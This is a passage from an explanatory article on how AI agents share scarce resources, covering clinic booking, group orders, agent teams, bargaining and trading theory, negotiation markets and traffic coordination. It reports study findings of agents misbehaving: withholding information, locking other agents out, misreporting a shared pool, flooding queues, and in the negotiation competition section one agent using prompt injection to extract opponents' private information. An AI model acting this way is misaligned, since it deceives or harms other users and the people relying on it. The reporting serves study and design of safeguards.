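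Silent teams often did as well as peer-to-peer teams, whose agents could message each other, and sometimes did better. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5's silent team succeeded 81.0% of the time and its peer-to-peer team 69.5%. Qwen's silent team was ahead by about four points, and only GPT-5.6 Terra's was behind. Agents in silent teams could still share information by reading and writing notes on patients' records. Sending a message also ended an agent's turn, so an agent that wrote to a colleague before booking a slot delayed its patient.

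Teams sometimes failed to book a patient for reasons other than missing information. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. Opus 5's agents tended to book these patients for a later day, apparently to avoid disturbing a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a place on the waiting list, gave self-care advice or suggested the emergency department. Under the clinic's written procedure, agents were supposed to move routine patients when someone sicker needed the slot.

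The best remedy was a set of three instructions:

- Before offering an urgent caller anything other than an appointment today, look for a routine appointment to move.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book the appointment before doing anything else, including messaging a colleague.

These instructions raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%, well above their coordinators' scores. The coordinators again didn't get the same instructions, and might have improved too. But the result does show that separate agents can share a calendar very well if they have a clear procedure. It helps that medical urgency gives every agent the same ranking, so they only had to follow it and didn't need to bargain over whose patient mattered more.

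### Ordering before reading the messages

In the last setting, a group of 4, 8 or 16 people orders food together or books a trip, and one of them has a special request. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease and loves one restaurant's certified gluten-free dishes, but has left a note asking the others not to spend the budget on them. Two plain gluten-free side dishes from a different restaurant will do. If the group orders from that restaurant and follows his note, the total is $91.90, so an agent that chose Darius a more expensive meal out of kindness would leave too little for somebody else. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a DoorDash tool already lets several people's agents add to one cart.

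Coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams, and silent teams rarely honoured it. The ranking was the same in nine scenarios where the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

The teams' problem was mostly timing. In 94 to 99% of runs where a team placed an order, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order. But that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67% of those runs, because the system held each message until the recipient finished its current turn. Teams honoured the request in 56 to 68% of orders when it arrived in time and 19 to 36% when it didn't, so late delivery doesn't explain all the failures.

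Agents also undid one another's choices. In 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the dish the person had asked for. One run with Sonnet 5 had 519 of these changes. More than half of the Claude teams' runs also contained an unsupported claim about a person, stated as fact. A Claude model identified these claims, and its judgements were not checked against human ones. Paliskara and colleagues haven't established that either behaviour caused the lower scores.

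House rules helped but didn't solve the problem. They required agents to wait until everybody had something in the order, and to get permission from a person's agent before changing that person's items. With these rules, Opus 5's teams honoured the request 58% of the time instead of 44%, and Sonnet 5's 61% instead of 37%. Agents still often broke the rules. In more than 90% of the harmful changes to another person's items, the agent acted before hearing anything from that person's agent.

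Software that enforced a rule worked better. The researchers reran failed team runs with different safeguards. Many succeeded the second time by luck alone, so the safeguards should be compared with the first row of the table.

| Change to the failed runs | Opus 5 succeeded | Sonnet 5 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The system blocks the order until the agent placing it has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
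| The same, plus notes on each item and approval from each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Giving one agent sole control of the order made no real difference, since a lead agent can order too early as easily as any other. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages dealt with this fault. It also left the agents free to choose the food, so it restricts them much less than handing everything to a coordinator.

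### How far the results favour a coordinator

The coordinator had advantages that it might lack in practice. It received all the users' requests directly, and nobody tried to mislead it, so these tests leave out exaggerated claims, the problem that payments are meant to solve. In the dinner scenario, the coordinator could also read all four colleagues' health notes, which people might be unwilling to share with an agent that serves the whole office.

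Sonnet 5's coordinator achieved less than a third of the value possible with the compute budget. For four of the five models, the peer-to-peer team beat the coordinator in between three and seven of the 25 budget scenarios. For the fifth, Opus 5, the coordinator won all 22 scenarios that the researchers could score. Changing the jobs' values while keeping their order of priority hardly changes these counts.

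Supporters of negotiation can fairly object that many of the teams never negotiated. When an agent doesn't act, or places an order without reading its messages, we learn little about how well agents bargain once they are paying attention. But somebody who sends an agent to share a resource needs it to take part as well as bargain well, and giving agents a way to talk didn't ensure that they took part. Talking also uses a lot of tokens. One pass through 74 of the scenarios with peer-to-peer teams of Opus 5 uses about 3.4 billion, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together.

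The successful remedies all added a rule or authority to the team, and most left each user with a separate agent. They also depended on someone diagnosing the fault correctly. For example, adding a lead fixed the compute budget problem, made results worse in the hardest merge queue and did nothing for group orders. An operator who doesn't yet know how a team will fail therefore has a good reason to start with a coordinator, if the users will accept one.

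Paliskara and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the scenarios with help from AI models. They designed every scenario so that users' requests would compete, which makes the gap look larger than it would be when demand is low and tokens are plentiful. In the clinic, they kept scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator had already handled successfully, which may have tilted the comparison in the coordinator's favour. Software scored the main outcomes from logs, but the takeover counts depend on an AI judge. The researchers plan to release the 74 scenarios outside the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which would let others test a coordinator and a team with identical instructions.

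### When everyone assumes that someone else will check

Idle agents are a problem even in teams where nobody's interests conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that shared one goal. A manager divided the work among eight programmers. The study tested five Claude models this way, with all nine agents running on the same model each time.

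In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, while discharging everyone else costs $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

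Teams of agents built programs that missed more sepsis cases than the programs built by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make its team of agents safer, or that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

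Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A programmer who has finished one part may never run the whole program on real patient data. A programmer who does run it and sees it miss cases may decide the fault is in someone else's part. An AI model read the logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but only 16% in the news task, which could be chance. Even the 84% is a correlation, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them at random.

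They then tried changes to make the teams safer. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| A group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| A written statement of the safety requirements | 15.2 | 5.3 |
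| Both the responsible programmer and the statement | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy in both tasks. The responsible programmer could edit any file, and teams with one were more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found. The written statement didn't make the sepsis teams test more, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, though an AI judge scored the proposals.

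These teams already had a central agent, a manager that saw the whole task and handed out the parts. Harmful programs still got through, even when programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager. The unguided lead at the merge queue had a similar problem. A central position seems to help only when the agent in it also has a clear statement of what the group as a whole must achieve and the power to act on it.

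That power is easier to grant in a team with one goal, where a programmer who rewrites a colleague's file to save patients is doing what everyone was asked to do. On a shared cluster, the same freedom would let one user's agent cancel another user's work, so the users would first have to agree on who holds that power and what it allows them to do to others' jobs. The evidence on responsibility comes entirely from Claude models. Other companies' agents may divide responsibility differently, since GPT and Qwen agents were much readier than Claude agents to interfere with their neighbours' jobs.

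## What happens when agents differ in speed or capability

In most of the experiments described so far, all the agents in a group ran on the same model and had the same time to act. Agents working for different users will often be less evenly matched. For example, OpenAI offers its personal agents running on GPT-6 Astra only to subscribers to two of its paid plans, according to the French technology site Clubic.

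A mismatch in speed or capability can do several kinds of harm, which call for different remedies. The weaker agent's user may get a smaller share of the same total, as when the agent pays $5 too much and the seller gains that $5. The total may also shrink, because agents miss good deals or withhold what others need. Or the system may become unstable, so that one agent's decision exhausts the resource or pushes prices far from reasonable levels. If a fishery collapses, for example, everyone is left with less.

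### How a slow reply costs an agent its share

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) how losses from delay can determine a bargain. Two agents divide something worth 1, such as a block of machine time. Agent A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or makes a counteroffer. They alternate offers until one is accepted, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each refusal delays the deal and so makes it worth less. An agent's *discount factor* measures this loss. If A's is 0.95, a share that arrives one round later is worth 95% as much to A as the same share now.

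Let d1 be A's discount factor and d2 be B's. Let *x* be the share A gets when A proposes, and *y* the share B gets when B proposes.

1. If B refuses A's offer, B can get *y* one round later, which is worth d2·*y* to B now. A offers B exactly that much and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − d2·*y*.
2. By the same reasoning, when B proposes, *y* = 1 − d1·*x*.
3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·*x*.
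4. Solving for *x* gives A's share:

*x* = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If A's discount factor is 0.95, B's is 0.90 and A makes the first proposal, A gets 0.10/0.145, or about 69%, and B gets 31%. If B goes first instead, B gets only about 34%, so patience matters much more here than going first. The agents agree immediately, so they lose nothing to delay. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

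Bargaining over a shared machine can favour the wrong user. A sensible scheduler would give priority to somebody with a deadline tonight over somebody who can wait until Friday. But the urgent user loses more from each delay in bargaining, so their agent has to settle for less.

Reply speed matters because it affects how long each refusal delays the deal. Suppose the resource loses 1% of its value to both users with every minute of delay, and A's agent takes one minute to prepare a counteroffer while B's takes nine. A refusal by A then delays the deal by one minute and a refusal by B delays it by nine, so d1 is 0.99 and d2 is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. The formula gives A about 90% of the resource. If both agents took one minute, A would get just over 50%. The two users are equally patient, and B's agent may reason just as well as A's, but A gets most of the resource because B's agent is slower.

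In the model, the split depends on the ratio of the agents' reply times, not their length, so agents that take one second and nine seconds should get almost the same split as slower agents with the same ratio. Real agents may ignore the small losses from such short delays. The model also assumes that each agent knows how much the other loses from delay and that neither has a better deal elsewhere. When agents don't know each other's patience, they may refuse reasonable offers to appear more patient than they are, which also reduces their combined gain.

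A platform can remove the advantage of speed by delivering offers on a fixed timetable. If it delivers them every ten minutes, a refusal delays both agents by ten minutes, and A gets about 53% because it proposes first. Tossing a coin to decide who proposes first would even out that remaining advantage. The drawback of the timetable is that any refusal wastes more of both users' time.

### The race to trade first

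Trading programs of unequal speed have competed in financial markets for decades. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, a program could profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the typical profit stayed about the same, even as firms spent more to capture it. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

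Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the way exchanges process orders. Suppose ten equally fast firms watch a share, and one of them, firm M, has offered to sell it at $100. Public news then raises the share's value to $101.

1. M sends a message to cancel its offer.
2. At the same moment, the other nine firms send orders to buy at $100.
3. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.
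4. M's message comes first only one time in ten. The rest of the time, another firm buys the share and M loses $1.

M takes such losses even though it did nothing careless and is as fast as its rivals, and to cover them it has to charge everyone who trades with it a little more. A firm that becomes even slightly faster than the others can win the dollar every time, so all ten firms have a reason to keep buying speed.

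The proposed remedy is a *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

1. The news arrives during the interval, and M has until the end of it to cancel. Arriving before M's cancellation no longer helps the other firms.
2. If M fails to cancel, the nine other firms are all bidding for a share worth $101 in the same auction.
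3. The auction gives the share to the highest bidder. Any firm that bids $100 loses to one that bids $100.50, so the price rises to about $101.
4. M receives about $101 and loses almost nothing.

Speed still helps when news arrives just before the interval closes. If one firm is a thousandth of a second faster than M and each interval lasts a tenth of a second, about 1% of news arrives late enough for this advantage to matter. Even then, two equally fast firms would bid against each other and push up the price, so batching makes firms compete on price instead of speed.

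Each prize is small, but there are many. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill examined messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and together they made up about a fifth of trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

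The same change could help agents that share a machine. A first-come, first-served queue rewards the agent that asks most often, which is why Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue with requests. An operator could instead collect requests for a minute, count one per user, and choose among them by priority, by sealed bid or at random. An agent would then gain nothing by asking 30 times a second. The interval has to be long enough for the slowest agent to reply, and running jobs can use many tokens in that time. Jobs on the overnight cluster use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so a ten-minute wait with everything running would use 3.2 million. Batching also doesn't stop a more capable agent from using the same minute to work out a better bid.

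### When fast programs destabilise a market

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in the Flash Crash. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Traders were already nervous when an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

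High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The high trading volume led the selling program to sell faster, although few firms wanted to keep what it was selling. The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The disruption spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a penny.

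An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Five seconds is a very long time for a trading program, and the pause broke the loop in which each program's trades triggered the next. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel, so the selling program was probably not the only cause.

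This crash happened because one program misread what faster programs were doing, at a speed that left people little time to intervene. It didn't depend on a fast agent outbargaining a slow one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI agents are beginning to trade at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, and they list systemic economic risk and greater inequality among the likely problems.

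Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 deliberately give language-model agents different speeds, and most experiments from those years are designed in ways that hide any effect speed might have. In *SCARCE*, negotiating doesn't use up an agent's working time. Other experiments have agents act in rounds, so a quick reply doesn't get an agent an extra turn. The prediction that slow agents will get worse deals therefore rests mainly on theory and on evidence from markets of much simpler programs.

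One of Anthropic's experiments gives some indirect evidence about agents that differ in speed. Three agents running the same model shared a machine, each with instructions to translate the same program into a different language. Some agents locked the others out. Models of the Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable at the time, often did this before seeking a peaceful solution, although 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The researchers note that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In a mixed group, a faster agent might lock out a slower one before the slower one could propose a truce, but the experiment didn't test that.

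### Stronger models get better prices

There is better evidence on capability. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then haggled without further human help. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. They exchanged goods only according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

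| Comparison | Estimated advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but possibly due to chance |

The average item cost $20.05, so a user with the weaker model lost about an eighth of the price on a typical deal. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Most of what these users lost went to the users they traded with. The missing deals may also have reduced the total gain for all users, unless other agents made equally good trades for the same items.

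Users of the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They had seen the results of all four markets before they answered. Perhaps they cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. Whatever the reason, an operator can't rely on users to complain when their agents get worse deals.

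Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made little difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the gap. Buyers who gave it didn't pay less.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) repeated the comparison with books. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

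Clubic gives the figures for the trial, which involved 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to help everyone leave with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a book lower on their list twice as often. But being ruthless raised an agent's score by only 0.02 points, while running on Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12. The score used Claude's own ranking of the books for each person. In a separate check, Claude's ranking of ten books agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A strong agent can therefore succeed in getting a book that Claude ranked highly but its user doesn't much want. Anthropic found that this lack of information about people's preferences held the market back more than poor trading did.

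### When only the instructions differ

Good instructions can matter a lot when everyone has the same model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Each agent negotiated with all the others over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. The lease and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

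The researchers had another model rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached agreement more often. They also earned more points in the negotiations over several issues, even though they earned fewer points per deal. Failed talks earn nothing, so suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations at an average of 48 points, and a cold one closes 70% at 55. The warm agent averages about 43 points per negotiation and the cold one 38.5. Dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they reached.

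These results are consistent with Anthropic's. Vaccaro and colleagues held the model constant, so any lasting difference between agents had to come from their instructions. Participants in their competition also had days to test and revise their instructions, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in a short interview. A person with a weak model and expert instructions might do as well as one with a strong model and ordinary instructions, but neither experiment compared the two directly.

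Some instructions exploited weaknesses that human negotiators don't have. One of the most effective agents got opponents to reveal private information by using *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands in a message in the hope that the other agent will obey them. Weaker models may be easier to mislead in other ways. Anthropic tested agents that had to choose a route using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often that source lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

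### Stronger agents don't always make a stronger group

A group of capable agents can still waste its resources. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested groups in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten agents held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public list showed who held each piece. Agents could request any piece they lacked, and an agent that sent a piece also kept it. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted itself.

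A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79% as many. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while groups of the smaller o3-mini completed 50%. Across the eight models, a model's general ability had no clear relationship with its group's score.

To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues let software take over either the requests or the replies. The table shows the results as percentages of the simple program's total.

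| Model | Agents do everything | Software answers the requests | Software makes the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |

When software answered every request, o3's agents did almost perfectly, so they could ask for information and finish tasks. They still did badly when software made the requests, because they didn't send what other agents needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents, by contrast, shared readily but often failed to ask for information or submit finished work.

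Yadav and colleagues describe o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as failing to cooperate, and the agents' private reasoning included explicit plans to withhold information. This description is less convincing for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95% of requests when they made the requests themselves, and the group did much better than when software sent requests on their behalf. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed them.

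Greater capability did help in another of Anthropic's tests. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17 to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right, whichever model it used, so for most models pooling the facts would have helped much more than discussion did.

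Both tests compared strong groups with weak ones, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. They therefore don't show what happens when one strong agent joins several weak ones. The strong agent might correct the others' mistakes or lead them into its own. Minegishi and colleagues found that the strongest model's label usually prevails, which suggests that the strong agent would at least have more influence than the others.

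### One agent with power over the rest

An agent can also dominate because the rules give it more power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120. They take money from it in each of 12 rounds, and whatever remains doubles, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good.

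Taking $3 from the pool earns an agent $1 but lowers the payment that each of the four agents receives by 75 cents. The taker therefore gains a net 25 cents in that round, while each of the others loses 75 cents. This makes the game a social dilemma even among equals, who can each take up to $30 a round. Borah then gave one agent extra powers. The table shows average results for six models, with five runs per model in each version.

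| Version | Powers of the fourth agent | Runs in which the pool lasted | Total earned by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | None | 90% | $912 |
| Boss | Sees what the others take, then chooses, with the same $30 limit | 47% | $625 |
| King | Sees what the others take, then may take everything left | 23% | $308 |
| King who reports | As above, and also tells the others how much is in the pool, truthfully or not | 13% | $260 |

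The boss can't take more than the others, and its only advantage is moving last. Yet the pool survived about half as often. A very fast agent could gain the same advantage with a real resource by waiting until the others had committed and then acting just before the deadline. Sealed, simultaneous choices, as in a batch auction, would prevent that.

The group's total fell much further than the equality of its members' shares. Across the eleven models Borah tested, equality fell by 4.3% with a boss, 14.6% with a king and 28.6% with a king who could misreport the pool. Measuring only equality could miss most of the damage, because a pool that collapses in the second round leaves everyone with about the same small sum.

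The limit on the boss made a large difference for some models. With GPT-5, the pool survived every run with a boss and none with a king, who had no limit. Other models restrained themselves without one. With GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the pool survived every run with an ordinary king, though with GPT-4o it survived only 60% of runs when the king could misreport. The pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share of the remaining money.

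GPT-4o mini always picked a sustainable amount when Borah posed the choice as a test question, but as king it usually emptied the pool in the first round, so poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain the collapses. The agents couldn't talk, punish the king or leave, so the results describe unchecked power and don't show how often real users would put up with it. The king also ran on the same model as its subjects, so the results don't show whether a more capable king would do better or worse.

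### Which remedies address which harm

A user who gets a worse share because of a weak agent could be given a better agent. Vaccaro sees negotiating agents as a chance for people who could never afford a professional negotiator. But she told the Financial Times that they could widen inequality if the best ones go mainly to the wealthy, NDTV Profit reports. A platform could provide the same model to both sides, or limit how much an agent can gain through skill. If everyone pays the same price, as in Google's auction for its own machines, nobody can haggle for a discount. Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions to allocate resources fairly among agents. However, equal models or a common price won't help a user with less to spend, and *SCARCE* found that unequal budgets could let one agent keep outbidding the rest. Anthropic is reportedly considering norms for how its agents should treat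 the other side.

Users may not notice a bad deal, so someone else has to check for one. A platform could compare the prices that different models get for similar items and tell users how theirs compares. It could also rerun a sample of negotiations with the agents' models swapped, much as Anthropic did, and measure how much the outcomes change.

The agents in Yadav and colleagues' groups already ran on equal models, so equalizing the models wouldn't have helped. The right remedy depended on why a group was losing value. Groups that had trouble carrying out the task doubled their output when explicitly told to ask for what they lacked, send what others asked for and immediately submit finished work. A small bonus for sharing truthfully helped groups that withheld information. Hiding how much the other agents had completed helped some models, perhaps by making the task seem less like a contest,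 but it took away information that stronger models used. Operators can test for the cause as the researchers did, by automating one side of the exchange and seeing whether the group improves.

Unstable systems need limits that don't depend on the agents' judgement. Borah's results support a cap on what any single agent can take, enforced by the resource itself, and a measurement of the stock that doesn't come from the agent with the most to gain. The Flash Crash supports an automatic pause when prices or use change too quickly. However, a cap can leave capacity idle when demand is low, and a pause delays even urgent jobs. A five-second pause is usually acceptable on a cluster, but not when a fast car is closing on a slow one.

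## Do vehicles, aircraft and network traffic manage without a controller?

Roads, airspace and computer networks have had fast and slow users for decades, and engineers have measured how well different ways of sharing them work. Nearly all of these systems have rules, but several work without a controller to decide each user's turn.

### Streets without signs

On a *shared-space street*, designers remove many of the signs, signals and kerbs that normally determine who waits. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians have to watch one another and use eye contact to work out who yields. Moody and Melia's *Shared space* (2011) credits the approach to Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer who expected drivers to slow down if they were unsure who had priority. In game theory terms, Monderman removed the shared signal behind a correlated equilibrium and relied on road users anticipating each other instead.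 *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017) analyses video from a street in Hamburg, where drivers and pedestrians often let each other go first out of courtesy, whatever the traffic rules required.

The best-known example is the Laweiplein, a junction in the Dutch town of Drachten. It carries almost 20,000 cars a day, according to Wastewater Digest's *Care to Share?*, and the town replaced its traffic lights in 2003. Widely quoted figures put collisions there at 36 in the four years before the change and 2 in the two years after. However, the new design includes a roundabout, which tends to reduce serious collisions, and two years is a short time. Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023) point out in *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation* that few studies have measured safety before and after a conversion to shared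 space.

The evidence on delay is better. Streetsblog (2016) reports a study of six shared junctions where pedestrians waited less than a second on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in a simulation of the same junctions with traffic lights. Drivers' delays were 56 to 207 seconds shorter than at a simulated four-way stop. All six junctions had a single lane of motor traffic on each approach, so the results may not apply to wider roads.

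Traffic speed and volume both limit the approach. *Manual for Streets* (2007), a British design guide, cites research that found pedestrians used the whole of a street without kerbs only when traffic was below about 100 vehicles an hour. Above that, they treated the vehicles' usual path as a road to cross. The Department for Transport's *Shared Space* (2011) recommended designing such streets for no more than 20 miles an hour, and preferably less than 15. Drachten's junction carries far more than 100 vehicles an hour, so pedestrians may not be able to wander freely there even if it works well as a junction.

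The people with the least protection also do most of the yielding. The Global Cycling Network's *Anarchy, utopia, and failure* reports that pedestrians gave way first in 72% of encounters in Ashford, an English town with a much-praised scheme, and that most blind people found shared spaces frightening and dangerous. A blind pedestrian can't make eye contact, and may need a kerb to tell where the road begins. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) notes that other pedestrians have reported anxiety around fast vehicles, and that some took longer routes to reach a marked crossing. An average delay of under a second leaves out people who stopped using the space. In 2018, the British government withdrew its guidance and asked councils to pause new schemes without kerbs on busy streets.

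### Booking a path through a junction

Driverless cars can judge distances and speeds more precisely than people, so they could cross a junction much closer together if something coordinated them. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes an *intersection manager*, a program at each junction that takes bookings from cars.

1. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it will turn.
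2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path and notes which tiles the car would cover at each moment.
3. If nobody else has booked those tiles for those moments, the manager confirms the booking and fixes how the car may accelerate while crossing.
4. If there is a clash, the manager rejects the request. The car slows down and asks again, and it may not enter without a booking.

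A lost message can delay a car but can't cause a collision, because a car that hears nothing assumes that it has no booking.

Dresner and Stone first simulated a junction with one lane in each direction. At about one car a second, traffic exceeded the capacity of every traffic light they tried. The manager, using a grid of just four tiles, added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. In a busier simulation with three lanes each way and cars turning, the average delay reached only about 0.35 seconds.

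One early version could deadlock because cars had to keep a constant speed while crossing. A car that arrived slowly held its tiles for longer and slowed the next one, until traffic almost stopped. Allowing cars to accelerate in the junction solved this. The basic manager also serves requests in the order they arrive, which favours whoever asks first, as in the speed races on stock exchanges. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) tests auctioning the bookings instead.

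Slower users can lose out here too. When 5% of the simulated drivers were human, the manager gave them a green light one lane at a time and let driverless cars book the rest of the junction. The average delay fell sharply, but the human drivers waited much longer than average and, in light traffic, longer than they would have at an ordinary traffic light.

The close spacing also makes a breakdown more dangerous. Cars in the junction don't react to what would normally look like an imminent crash, because they rely on the bookings. Dresner and Stone made one car stop suddenly and counted how many cars crashed, including the one that stopped.

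| Manager's response | Three lanes each way | Six lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops taking bookings | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also warns every car | 1.4 | 1.8 |

These figures assume that the manager learns of the crash immediately. With a five-second delay, about as many cars crashed as when the manager sent its warning at once but no car received it.

The manager is a central controller, but only for one junction, and each car drives itself everywhere else. Quiet junctions may not need a manager. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) tested a mediating rule in which each car repeatedly broadcasts when it plans to cross. A stopped car has priority over a moving one. If both cars are moving, the one that will leave the junction first has priority. If both are stopped, the one on the right does. If four cars are each waiting for the car on their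 right, the car with the lowest vehicle identification number goes first.

This system handled about 0.7 cars a second, twice as many as a four-way stop. Below 0.3 cars a second, most cars crossed without slowing down to wait. Above 0.7, queues began to form, so VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest using a manager. They also admit that a car could gain priority by falsely announcing that it had stopped, and propose spot checks.

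### When San Francisco's signals went dark

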